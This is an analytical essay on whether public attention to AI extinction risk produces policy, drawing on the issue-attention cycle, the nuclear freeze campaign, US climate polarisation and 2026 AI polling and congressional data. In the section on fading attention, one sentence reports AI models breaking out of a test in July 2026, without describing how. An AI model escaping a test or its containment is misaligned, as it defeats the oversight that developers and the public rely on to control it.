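Downs based the cycle on general observation. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it against US government records. The paper also pointed out that Downs had left unclear whether people realise the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If the government acts first, the burst of interest produces agencies and programmes, which don't automatically disappear when the public gets bored.

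Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. They compared these peaks with Gallup's "most important problem" polls in twelve policy areas. Government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven areas and in the following decade in four. The government's peak came first only in welfare. Because the comparison is by decade, officials may still have moved before the public did in some of the seven areas where the peaks coincided.

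In the five areas that Peters and Hogwood compared, activity fell after the peak decade but was still on average 66% higher than before it. Comparing the periods requires some care because their "decades" differ in length. The 1930s start in March 1933 and the 1970s run until the middle of 1982, so the table divides their counts by the number of years in each period.

| Policy area | Peak decade | Events per year before the peak | Events per year after the peak |
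|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The table leaves out education, Peters and Hogwood's fifth area, because their counts put its busiest decade in the 1970s, at the end of the data. The increases in defence and international affairs probably owe more to the Cold War than to anything Downs described. Of the two remaining areas, welfare and transportation, only welfare supports the idea that activity stays higher after a peak, so the evidence is weaker than the 66% suggests. Counting reorganisations is also a crude way to measure policy, as Peters and Hogwood acknowledge, since a government can move an office between departments without changing what it does.

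President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency in December 1970, during the wave of environmental concern that prompted Downs's essay. Hardly any Americans now call the environment the country's most important problem, but the agency still exists. Downs's own example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's "War on Poverty" and was still operating in 1972, after interest in poverty had faded. Congress replaced it in 1975, and the Reagan administration closed its successor in 1981. But Head Start, a preschool programme the office launched in 1965, is still running.

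Fading attention therefore seriously limits policy mainly when a government creates nothing lasting while attention is at its peak. If it does create an agency or a law, campaigners then have to defend it after most voters have forgotten about it. That is usually easier than creating a new one, because the veto points in the American system now protect the existing agency or law.

### The nuclear freeze at its peak

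The nuclear freeze campaign is harder to reconcile with the view that raising awareness leads to policy action. In the early 1980s it got millions of Americans to think about a war that could destroy humanity, and most of them agreed with its demand, but the government did not adopt a freeze.

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed the freeze to a meeting of peace groups in December 1979. The United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and each could verify that the other had stopped. Some peace groups were already asking the United States to stop by itself. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt if it applied to both sides. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg and a fellow activist drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984 to win over peace groups first, then major national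 organisations, then the general public through a large education effort, and finally to take the issue into elections. Campaigners who argue today that raising public awareness of AI extinction risk leads to policy action have much the same sequence in mind.

The plan worked well for about three years. Most of the figures below come from Wittner and from Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a history based on documents in Reagan's presidential library.

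| Date | Measure of support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Votes in towns in western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 backed a freeze |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 backed a freeze |
| March 1982 | *Newsweek* poll | 60% in favour |
| 12 June 1982 | Rally in New York | Nearly a million people |
| September and November 1982 | State ballots | Freeze won in 9 of 10 states |
| 1983 | Average of five national polls | 72% in favour, 20% against |
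| 4 May 1983 | House of Representatives | Resolution passed, 278–149 |
| Autumn 1983 | Senate | Resolution rejected |

The ballots covered about a third of the American electorate, and Wittner calls them the largest referendum on a single issue in the country's history. By November 1983 more than 370 city councils and one or both chambers of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the freeze.

People could agree with the demand for a freeze without knowing much about the campaign. In the March 1982 *Newsweek* poll, 43% of people had not heard of it. Support was also weaker than it appeared in national polls. In California, Reagan's home state, the freeze passed by only 52% to 48% after he and his officials campaigned against it, even though its supporters spent about $2 million on advertising.

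None of these votes was binding. States have no authority over nuclear weapons, so Wisconsin's vote for the freeze could only send a message to Washington, unlike a town's vote in 2026 to ban a data centre. The House resolution was weak too. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) summarises it as telling American negotiators to pursue an immediate, verifiable freeze, but also to decide "when and how" to achieve one. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* calls the resolution "largely symbolic", and just before the final vote Reagan's supporters added a clause that would cancel a freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan called this amendment "especially welcome". About a week later, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new ten-warhead long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped.

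The Republican-controlled Senate then rejected a similar resolution. Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed a freeze resolution anyway, and the 278 votes out of 427 in the House (65%) were seven short of the two thirds needed to override him.

The freeze campaign still had the public's attention when the Senate rejected its proposal in the autumn of 1983, so fading attention can't explain the defeat. Support in the polls was as high as it had been a year earlier, and that November nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war in Kansas. The campaign lost because Republicans controlled the Senate and the president could veto a bill. Even if the freeze had become law, a mutual halt would have needed Soviet agreement.

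### Why the campaign faded

Wittner writes that news coverage of the freeze dropped quickly after 1983 and that the campaign merged with an older disarmament group in 1987. This was attention decay in the strict sense, because the problem had not gone away. The world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until 1986, when they held about 70,000 warheads.

One cause was that Reagan changed how he talked about nuclear war. During his first year in office, members of his administration had spoken openly about fighting and winning one. On 17 April 1982, a few weeks after senators announced a freeze resolution, he said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. By January 1984 he was calling for the elimination of all nuclear weapons.

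At least some of this was strategy. Maar quotes a 1982 memo in which James Cicconi, a White House aide, argued that the administration had to adopt the language of a freeze if it wanted to "co-opt" a significant part of the movement. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that he had instructed officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days (*Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*). Reagan was not always conciliatory. In November 1982 he said that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, a claim the FBI's own report did not support.

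In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system that would shoot down incoming missiles. It offered Americans safety from nuclear war without a treaty or having to trust the Soviet Union. Downs had noted that Americans at first tend to expect a technological solution to nearly every problem, because it spares them a sacrifice. Maar thinks the proposal took away the campaign's momentum, and some of Reagan's allies had hoped it would. In July 1982 the physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him as an effective reply to freeze supporters. But support for the freeze still averaged 72% in polls from 1983, so if missile defence hurt the campaign, it probably did so more by making the freeze seem less urgent than by changing people's minds about it.

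The campaign also did badly in electoral politics. It set up a group called Freeze Voter '84, and the Democratic Party put the freeze in its platform. But many politicians had found that they could support the freeze and still vote for new missiles, and Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, didn't make arms control a central issue. Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. Maar believes that support for the freeze had started to weaken after September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board.

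In *How to Save the World*, Meyer, a sociologist who has studied the freeze since the 1980s, uses this history to dispute Downs's explanation that attention fades because people get tired or bored. Meyer argues that protest declines when political institutions seem capable of managing the problem, even if they haven't solved it. A demand such as "stop the arms race" holds a diverse coalition together, but once negotiations begin, many of its members no longer see a reason to march.

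If Downs is right, campaigners need to get a law passed before people tire of the subject. They also have to worry about concessions if Meyer is right, because a government can persuade most activists to stop campaigning by appearing to respond. The freeze fits Meyer's explanation better, since support for the demand held steady through 1983 while Reagan softened his language and offered alternatives. But nobody polled people who had stopped attending meetings to find out whether they felt reassured or worn out, and both may have been common.

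Meyer's explanation suggests that the Trump administration's accord with the AI industry and its demand for safety audits could lower the pressure for a law without making any model safer, if voters take them as a sign that somebody is in charge.

### What the campaign achieved

Neither government agreed to the freeze Forsberg proposed. But in December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched medium-range missiles. Larger cuts followed in the 1990s. Meyer (2012), in *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?*, describes the outcome as both less and more than most activists had imagined possible. Historians still disagree about how much of this outcome the campaign caused.

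Those who credit the movement have good evidence that it worried the White House. Wittner interviewed many of the officials involved, including McFarlane, who told him that the administration had seen the freeze as a threat to its weapons budget and to Reagan's re-election. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted the plan for the 1984 campaign, called public fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability". This testimony is fairly credible because it comes from the movement's opponents, who had little reason to exaggerate its importance.

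The pressure reached policy partly through Congress. In December 1982, Congress refused to release money to start building the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway wrote in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983) that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapon. The administration had proposed 200 missiles and eventually got 50. To get even those, McFarlane said, "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". Public attention thus gave legislators bargaining power in a yearly budget vote, although it could not get a freeze resolution through the Senate.

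*Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) provides a broader test. It statistically analyses American decisions to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War, and finds that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of those decisions. However, protest tends to grow when a government has moved unusually far from arms control, and such a government might move back towards the usual policy anyway. The study is also limited to decisions to seek talks, and reaching an agreement requires a willing partner as well.

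Other historians give more of the credit to Reagan himself. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (Leffler, 2018) argues that his sincere wish to abolish nuclear weapons, which many of his advisers disdained, mattered more than his arms build-up. On this view, his 1984 speeches expressed what he already believed. Maar replies that this view leaves out the domestic politics of the time, and that Reagan was more a performer than a policymaker on nuclear diplomacy.

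The strongest rival explanation is Soviet economic decline. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that scholars had paid too little attention to how far it limited Soviet choices. In October 1986, shortly before meeting Reagan in Iceland, Gorbachev warned the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, that they would lose another round of the arms race. According to a transcript quoted by Slate, he told them that "we are at the limit of our capabilities". A Soviet leader in that position had reason to want a treaty regardless of American protests.

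Four months later Gorbachev gave the Politburo a different reason. He was proposing to separate medium-range missiles from the dispute over missile defence, a step that made the INF Treaty possible. Wittner quotes meeting notes in which he called this "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". Gorbachev could have needed to save money and also have chosen an offer that public opinion would make hard for Western governments to refuse.

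The order of events helps to separate these explanations. Reagan changed his language in April 1982 and his administration opened strategic arms talks that summer, almost three years before Gorbachev took power. Gorbachev can't have caused those changes, and public pressure is the most likely explanation for their timing. Soviet decline is harder to rule out, because it was already under way. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, reports Wohlforth's suggestion that new ideas began to reach the top Soviet leaders in about 1982 or 1983. But no major treaty followed until Gorbachev was in office, and by then the American movement had shrunk. Suri (2002) surveys the literature in *Explaining the End of the Cold War* and similarly concludes that a persuasive explanation needs both the leaders and the economic and social forces around them.

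The INF Treaty also shows how a peak of attention can matter years later. In November 1981, during huge protests in Western Europe, Reagan proposed that both sides give up medium-range missiles there. Some of his officials later said they had expected the Soviet Union to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted the idea in 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz judged that backing out would be "political dynamite". The administration had made a public commitment under pressure and couldn't easily drop it when the pressure fell. Most of that pressure was European, though, since the American campaign was still small in 1981.

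Public attention partly succeeded in the freeze campaign, but the campaign is a poor precedent for the claim that raising awareness of AI extinction risk leads to policy action. With more than 70% support, the movement probably pushed a hostile president into talks and reduced the number of missiles he could build. It could not get its central demand through Congress, even at the height of its popularity.

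### Has attention to AI risk faded?

Counts of news stories or searches are poor measures of attention to extinction risk. A count of stories that mention AI mostly picks up coverage of new products and share prices. Google Trends shows searches for a phrase relative to their highest point in the chosen period, so it can show a spike but not how many people were searching. Counts of official attention also pick up other AI topics. Stanford University's AI Index found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by about 21% between 2023 and 2024, but many of the legislators were talking about jobs, investment or faked images.

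Repeated polls are more useful, and they don't show the decline one would expect from Downs's account after the alarm of spring 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory's awareness figure has risen in every survey since then. Pew's measure of general concern about AI dipped only slightly, to 50% in 2025, before returning to its 2023 level. Hardly anyone has ever named AI as the country's most important problem, so that measure could not have fallen much.

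Governments' attention to safety did fade, as the names of the international summits roughly indicate. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, France an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and India an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Public awareness was rising over the same period, so a change of US president and competition with China are more likely reasons for the shift than a loss of public interest.

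Some results of the attention in 2023 nevertheless lasted. That year, Britain and the United States both set up government institutes to test frontier models. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In both cases a new government changed the organisation's name and purpose but didn't close it, a pattern Peters and Hogwood would recognise. When official interest fell, the European Union had a binding law, while the United States had an executive order that Trump could cancel.

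Official attention then returned in 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July, and was higher than in 2023, judging by the number and detail of the bills. Attention seems to build over repeated cycles rather than follow a single one, with officials' interest rising after an incident and then falling while public awareness keeps growing. However, this pattern is based on only two peaks, and continued progress in AI may explain the rise just as well.

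It is too early to say whether the second peak will last, because the Observatory's latest survey dates from about August, roughly a month after the incident. The freeze campaign stayed near its height for about 21 months, from March 1982 to the end of 1983. The same interval after July 2026 would end in April 2028.

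## Party division, and the climate campaign

If attention to AI risk lasts until April 2028, it will coincide with a US presidential campaign, when each party will be looking for differences to point out. Attention could then make a law less likely. Neither party usually holds the 60 Senate seats needed to end a filibuster, so an issue that one party adopts and the other rejects tends to stall, however many people care about it. This makes climate change a hard case for the claim that awareness leads to policy action. Nearly every American has heard of it, and campaigners have worked on it for more than thirty years, yet Congress repealed much of its largest climate law within three years of passing it.

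### How an issue becomes partisan

Few people have time to study carbon prices or safety tests for AI models. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that voters instead rely on shortcuts, such as the position of the party they already support, and may give little thought to accuracy. Political scientists call these signals elite cues, where "elite" means politicians, commentators and others with a large audience. An issue becomes partisan when leaders take opposing positions and their supporters follow them. Media coverage of the disagreement then exposes more people to the cues, which widens the gap between the two sides' supporters.

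John Zaller pointed out in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that attention has very different effects depending on whether leaders agree. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of each party's voters favour an AI safety law before they know what their leaders think, and that support within a party would move 30 points towards its leaders' position if every voter heard it, and proportionally less if fewer did.

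| Share of voters who hear their leaders | Both parties' leaders in favour | Only Democratic leaders in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% of Democrats, 56% of Republicans | 56% of Democrats, 44% of Republicans |
| 80% | 74% of Democrats, 74% of Republicans | 74% of Democrats, 26% of Republicans |

When the leaders agree, the extra attention raises overall support from 56% to 74%. When they disagree, the gap between the parties grows from 12 points to 48, and overall support stays at 50% if the parties are the same size.

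"Polarised" can mean that voters disagree, as Americans now do about what causes global warming, or that politicians are further apart than the people they represent. Wynes (2022) examined 401,539 tweets that 518 members of Congress posted in the six months before the 2020 election. Democrats wrote 92% of the 4,881 tweets in favour of climate action, and Republicans wrote all 138 against it. Yet how often members tweeted in favour was only weakly related to their constituents' support for action.

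People may also agree that something is a problem but disagree about the remedy. Egan and Mullin (2023) report in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, committed billions of dollars to flood protection and wetlands while blocking state and local efforts to cut emissions.

People can come to doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, asked Americans whether they accepted a scientific forecast of rising temperatures, after describing either a free-market remedy or government regulation. Among Republicans, 55% accepted the forecast when the remedy was free-market, compared with 22% when it was regulation. Nearly every proposal for preventing extinction from AI involves regulation, so some Republicans may come to doubt the risk for the same reason.

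### How Americans came to disagree about climate

In 1997, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, as Dunlap and McCright reported in *A Widening Gap* (2008). By March 2026, 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said so, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The parties are similarly divided on two other questions.

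| Answer to Gallup | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause, 2001 | 72% | 59% | 52% | 20 points |
| Human activity is the main cause, 2026 | 90% | 65% | 28% | 62 points |
| Worry "a great deal", average 2009–2016 | 49% | 29% | 15% | 34 points |
| Worry "a great deal", average since 2017 | 69% | 45% | 11% | 58 points |

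In 2026, 44% of Americans worried a great deal about climate change, close to the record high. But only 6% of Republicans did, their lowest figure so far.

Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans have also moved further apart on how much global warming matters to their vote. Yale and George Mason universities have surveyed voters on this since 2014, and EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* gives the results up to autumn 2025. Over those eleven years, the share of registered voters who called global warming very important to their vote rose by 3 points, to 35%. It rose by 12 points among liberal Democrats, to 65%, and fell by 4 points among conservative Republicans, to 4%. The parties are just as far apart on what to do. In a Pew survey from March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal climate policy, according to Insurance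 Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). The gap had been at least 51 points throughout the ten years that Pew had asked the question.

### What moved public concern

Concern about climate change has also swung sharply within a few years. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about it rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to *Shifting public opinion on climate change* from The Journalist's Resource. The scientific evidence did not weaken during that time.

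Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to explain swings like these. They combined 74 surveys from January 2002 to December 2010 into a quarterly index of concern, using the political scientist James Stimson's method for merging different pollsters' questions. They then tested how well several possible causes explained changes in the index. The table draws on their paper and on a summary, Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*.

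| Possible cause | Effect on public concern |
|---|---|
| Elite cues | The largest. Statements by Democrats in Congress raised concern, and Republican votes against environmental bills lowered it |
| The economy | Large. Concern fell in the recession |
| Media coverage | Significant, but coverage itself mostly followed politicians and the economy |
| Campaigning | Little, except for Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, which raised concern strongly for about a year |
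| Scientific information | Very small, and mostly from major reports and popular magazines |
| Extreme weather | None |

Gore's film came out in May 2006 and won an Academy Award, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. Few AI campaigners can expect that much publicity, yet the effect on public concern was brief, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that information alone will make concern last.

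State of the Planet (2012) reports that the analysis explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern, but it covered only 36 quarters, and a model can fit so few data points well partly by luck. Influence may also have run the other way, since politicians read polls and some Republicans may have voted against environmental bills because concern was already falling. Carmichael and Brulle's *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* extended the period to 2001–2013 and found that weather did affect concern, contrary to the earlier finding. Elite cues still mattered, and scientific information still had no effect.

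Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that many Republican voters became sceptical of climate change in reaction to Democratic politicians, rather than by following Republican ones. Using nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014, they found that cues from Democratic leaders were the most consistent predictor of climate scepticism, including among Republicans. ZME Science (2020) quotes their finding that these cues came before the changes in opinion. Gore's film reached millions of people, but on this account having him as the messenger also put Republicans off by linking global warming to Democrats.

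*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares American conservatives' views on global warming and evolution, both of which they are unusually likely to doubt. Conservatives who follow the news more are more sceptical about warming, but following the news makes no difference to their views on evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, one would expect news to matter about equally for both.

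*The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte 2025), however, found in a survey experiment that party cues as they appear in ordinary news reports barely changed most people's views on policy. This could be consistent with the climate studies, because twenty years of repetition may have a much larger effect than a single article. The result suggests that one senator's speech won't turn AI safety into a partisan issue.

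### From Kyoto to the Inflation Reduction Act

Agreement between the parties, rather than division, first stopped American climate policy, because both opposed paying for it. In July 1997, a few months before governments met in Kyoto to agree limits on emissions, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. It opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones over the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate.

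Ten years later the prospects looked better. Both 2008 presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it, so it would have failed without Republican votes. Egan and Mullin describe how Senate negotiators spent as much effort on doubtful Democrats as on Republicans. Senate leaders gave up on passing a bill in July 2010 without holding a floor vote.

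In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the campaign's strategy for its failure. Large environmental groups had negotiated a bargain with big companies in Washington, and expected enough Republicans to follow the companies' lead. They underestimated how fast conservative voters, broadcasters and activists were turning against climate policy from about 2007, and they had no strong organisation in congressional districts to push back. Their advertisements told the general public about a warming planet but gave people nothing specific to demand. Skocpol also thought cap and trade was too hard to explain, and preferred a version that would pay the permit revenue to households as a dividend.

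Others blame the recession. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, and opponents could call the bill a tax on energy. Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, attribute most of the fall in concern to the economy, noting that concern also fell in Europe, where Republicans could not have caused it. But Skocpol has a good reply: the same Congress passed Obama's health reform in March 2010, during the same recession and with no Republican votes. Health campaigners had first built a national network of local groups.

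Senate rules explain part of that difference. The health bill got exactly 60 votes in December 2009, all from Democrats and their allies, and Congress completed it through budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority of the Senate pass tax and spending measures. In April 2009 the Senate had voted 67 to 31 against using reconciliation for cap and trade. The climate bill therefore needed 60 votes, and a Republican had to replace every Democrat who refused to support it. The recession and industry opposition largely explain why Democrats from coal and manufacturing states wavered. Skocpol's account better explains why no Republicans replaced them. Low awareness explains neither, since concern had been near a peak only two years before the House voted.

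Egan and Mullin write that environmental groups responded to the defeat by putting less effort into persuading doubtful officeholders and more into mobilising people who were already concerned. Climate became a higher priority for Democrats, and those who broke with the party on it faced greater consequences. In August 2022 the Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie and every Republican opposed. Because the bill went through reconciliation, it relied on tax credits and spending, whereas the 2009 bill would have limited emissions. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat whose vote the bill needed, won concessions before supporting it.

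Republicans later used the same procedure to undo much of the law. Their tax and spending act of July 2025 ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and cut short those for wind and solar power, but kept credits for nuclear power and large batteries. The Senate vote was again 51 to 50. Senators had just removed the ban on state AI laws from the same act.

Egan and Mullin hoped in 2023 that local jobs would protect clean energy from party politics, because four solidly Republican states held 38% of the country's clean power capacity. The surviving credits suggest that the jobs did protect it a little. Public opinion in Republican members' districts didn't protect it much better. The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters' Wishes on Clean Energy* reports that between 58% and 68% of voters in the districts of Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, Jen Kiggans of Virginia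 and Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa were worried about global warming, and at least 60% supported a move to clean energy by 2050. All three voted for the repeal. They lost their seats in November 2026, but so did many other Republicans.

### What high awareness bought

Thirty years of climate campaigning in the United States led to some policy action, but never to a federal law that both parties wanted to keep. States passed clean energy laws in the 1990s and early 2000s, often with Republican support, though several Republican-led states later repealed or weakened theirs. Obama and Biden limited emissions by executive action, and Trump reversed those limits each time. The Inflation Reduction Act was a major law, and part of it survives.

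Campaigners with support from only one party also have to wait a long time between chances to pass a law. From the start of 1995 to the end of 2026, Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress for four years out of 32. This route would be even harder for AI campaigners, because reconciliation covers only taxes and spending. A rule that requires safety tests, or lets officials block a dangerous model, would probably not qualify.

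Britain passed a climate law with cross-party support. In 2005 the campaign group Friends of the Earth began calling for a legal duty on the government to cut emissions every year, and got its supporters to press their members of Parliament. David Cameron, who was trying to modernise the Conservative Party's image, backed a climate law in 2006 while in opposition, and the Labour government then introduced one. The House of Commons approved the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3 in October 2008, during a banking crisis. The act set a binding target for 2050 and created an independent committee to monitor progress.

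Labour had a majority and could have passed the Climate Change Act 2008 alone. Conservative support mattered more afterwards, because Conservatives governed from 2010 to 2024 and in 2019 tightened the target to net zero emissions. The agreement has since broken down, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act. Even so, both main parties accepted it for 17 years, far longer than the Inflation Reduction Act lasted intact.

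### Do American voters divide over AI?

American voters were at first little divided by party on AI, much as they had been on climate in 1997. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports a YouGov survey in which Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to think that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. By 2025 they were equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. An October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Some gaps between the parties have opened in 2026, including one on data centres, reported in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026).

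| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIOD, 2023 | AI could someday threaten the human race | 75% | 78% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 38% |
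| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |

The YouGov series on AI ending humanity is the most worrying for campaigners, because it measures concern about extinction itself. Conservatives were 3 points more concerned than liberals in 2023 and 17 points less concerned in 2026. Conservatives' concern hardly changed, so this isn't yet the climate pattern, in which one party's concern rose while the other's fell. A likely reason for the liberal increase is that Trump champions the AI industry, much as Republicans may have become more sceptical about climate because Democrats championed it. Ideology and party don't match exactly, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans may be smaller. YouGov found a gap of only 9 points, 46% to 37%, when it asked about any technology ending the human race.

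Voters agree more about regulation. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Even if everyone opposed were a Republican, they would be only about a third of Republicans. Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, found that 13% of Trump's voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies.

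The disagreement starts when a question mentions the drawbacks of slowing down. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September in which most people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They disagreed about whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Fear of falling behind China may divide the parties over AI policy, as energy prices divided them over climate policy.

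Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. When NBC News asked in March 2026 which party was better at handling AI, 20% of voters chose Republicans and 19% Democrats, with most of the rest answering "neither" or "about the same" (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026). In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The Associated Press reported that few people in the October AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage, though 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But Democrats led in trust on AI among likely voters in a September YouGov poll, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026).

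### Do their politicians?

Two attempts to map Congress's views on AI reached quite different conclusions. Newsweek scored every member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five topics, using votes, bills and public statements. Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, but far apart on data centres, at 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. That gap was more than three times as large as the one on national security, where *Media Monitor* (2026) gives the averages as 3.9 and 4.4.

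NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, from June 2026, found that members' views now largely follow party. Among the 256 members it could classify, nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in each party held the other party's majority view.

The method probably explains much of the difference. NOTUS gave each member one overall label, so a Republican who wants both more data centres and safety tests could count as "positive". It also covered only about half of Congress, and members who speak up about AI may be more partisan than those who don't. Its author calls the sorting subjective. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after the author contacted members, and several offices were anxious not to look hostile to AI. Newsweek's separate scores for each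 topic are more useful for judging whether a safety bill could pass, but similar party averages can hide a lot of disagreement. A party split evenly between scores of 1 and 5 would average 3, the same as a party where everyone scored 3.

Neither exercise measured concern about extinction. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. An AI model did the first round of grading, and Amram checked the grades for senators more thoroughly than those for House members. Forty-two senators is 18 short of the number needed to end a filibuster, and making such a statement does not commit a member to voting for a particular bill.

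Republican politicians are also divided among themselves. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, distinguishes a "Tech Right" of investors and their allies, who want light federal rules that override state laws, from populists in Trump's movement who distrust big technology companies. Columbia Gorge News reported that in December 2025 the White House, Ted Cruz and Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky were pushing to block state AI laws, while most other members of Congress wanted a more cautious approach. DeSantis has been among the loudest Republican supporters of state regulation. Davidson and Portuondo (2026), in *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress*, reported that Josh Hawley had sponsored a bill to protect households from data centres' electricity costs. A month later, Portuondo and Davidson (2026), in *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers*, found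 that the party still had no unified plan a week after Trump asked for legislation on those costs.

This split helps a safety bill. The 2009 climate bill passed the House because eight Republicans broke with their party, and Egan and Mullin show that such votes on climate have since become extremely rare. On AI, Republicans still sponsor bills that the White House may not want. Democrats aren't united either. When Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centres in March 2026, most lawmakers in both parties rejected it, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026).

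### Did the midterms make AI more partisan?

Democrats treated AI as a party issue in 2026. Newsweek reports that groups aligned with them spent $140 million on advertising against data centres. Trump wrote that communities without data centres would end up "backwards and poor". In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline".

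Democrats who may run for president in 2028 have also been talking more about technology. Mills and Curi describe an analysis of 21 of them, whose mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October. Technology became the second most common subject in their press releases, after jobs and the economy. A group that campaigns for technology regulation commissioned the analysis. The press releases' most common technology topics were data centres and phone bans in schools. Still, these statements are the kind of cue that Merkley and Stecula found Republicans reacting against.

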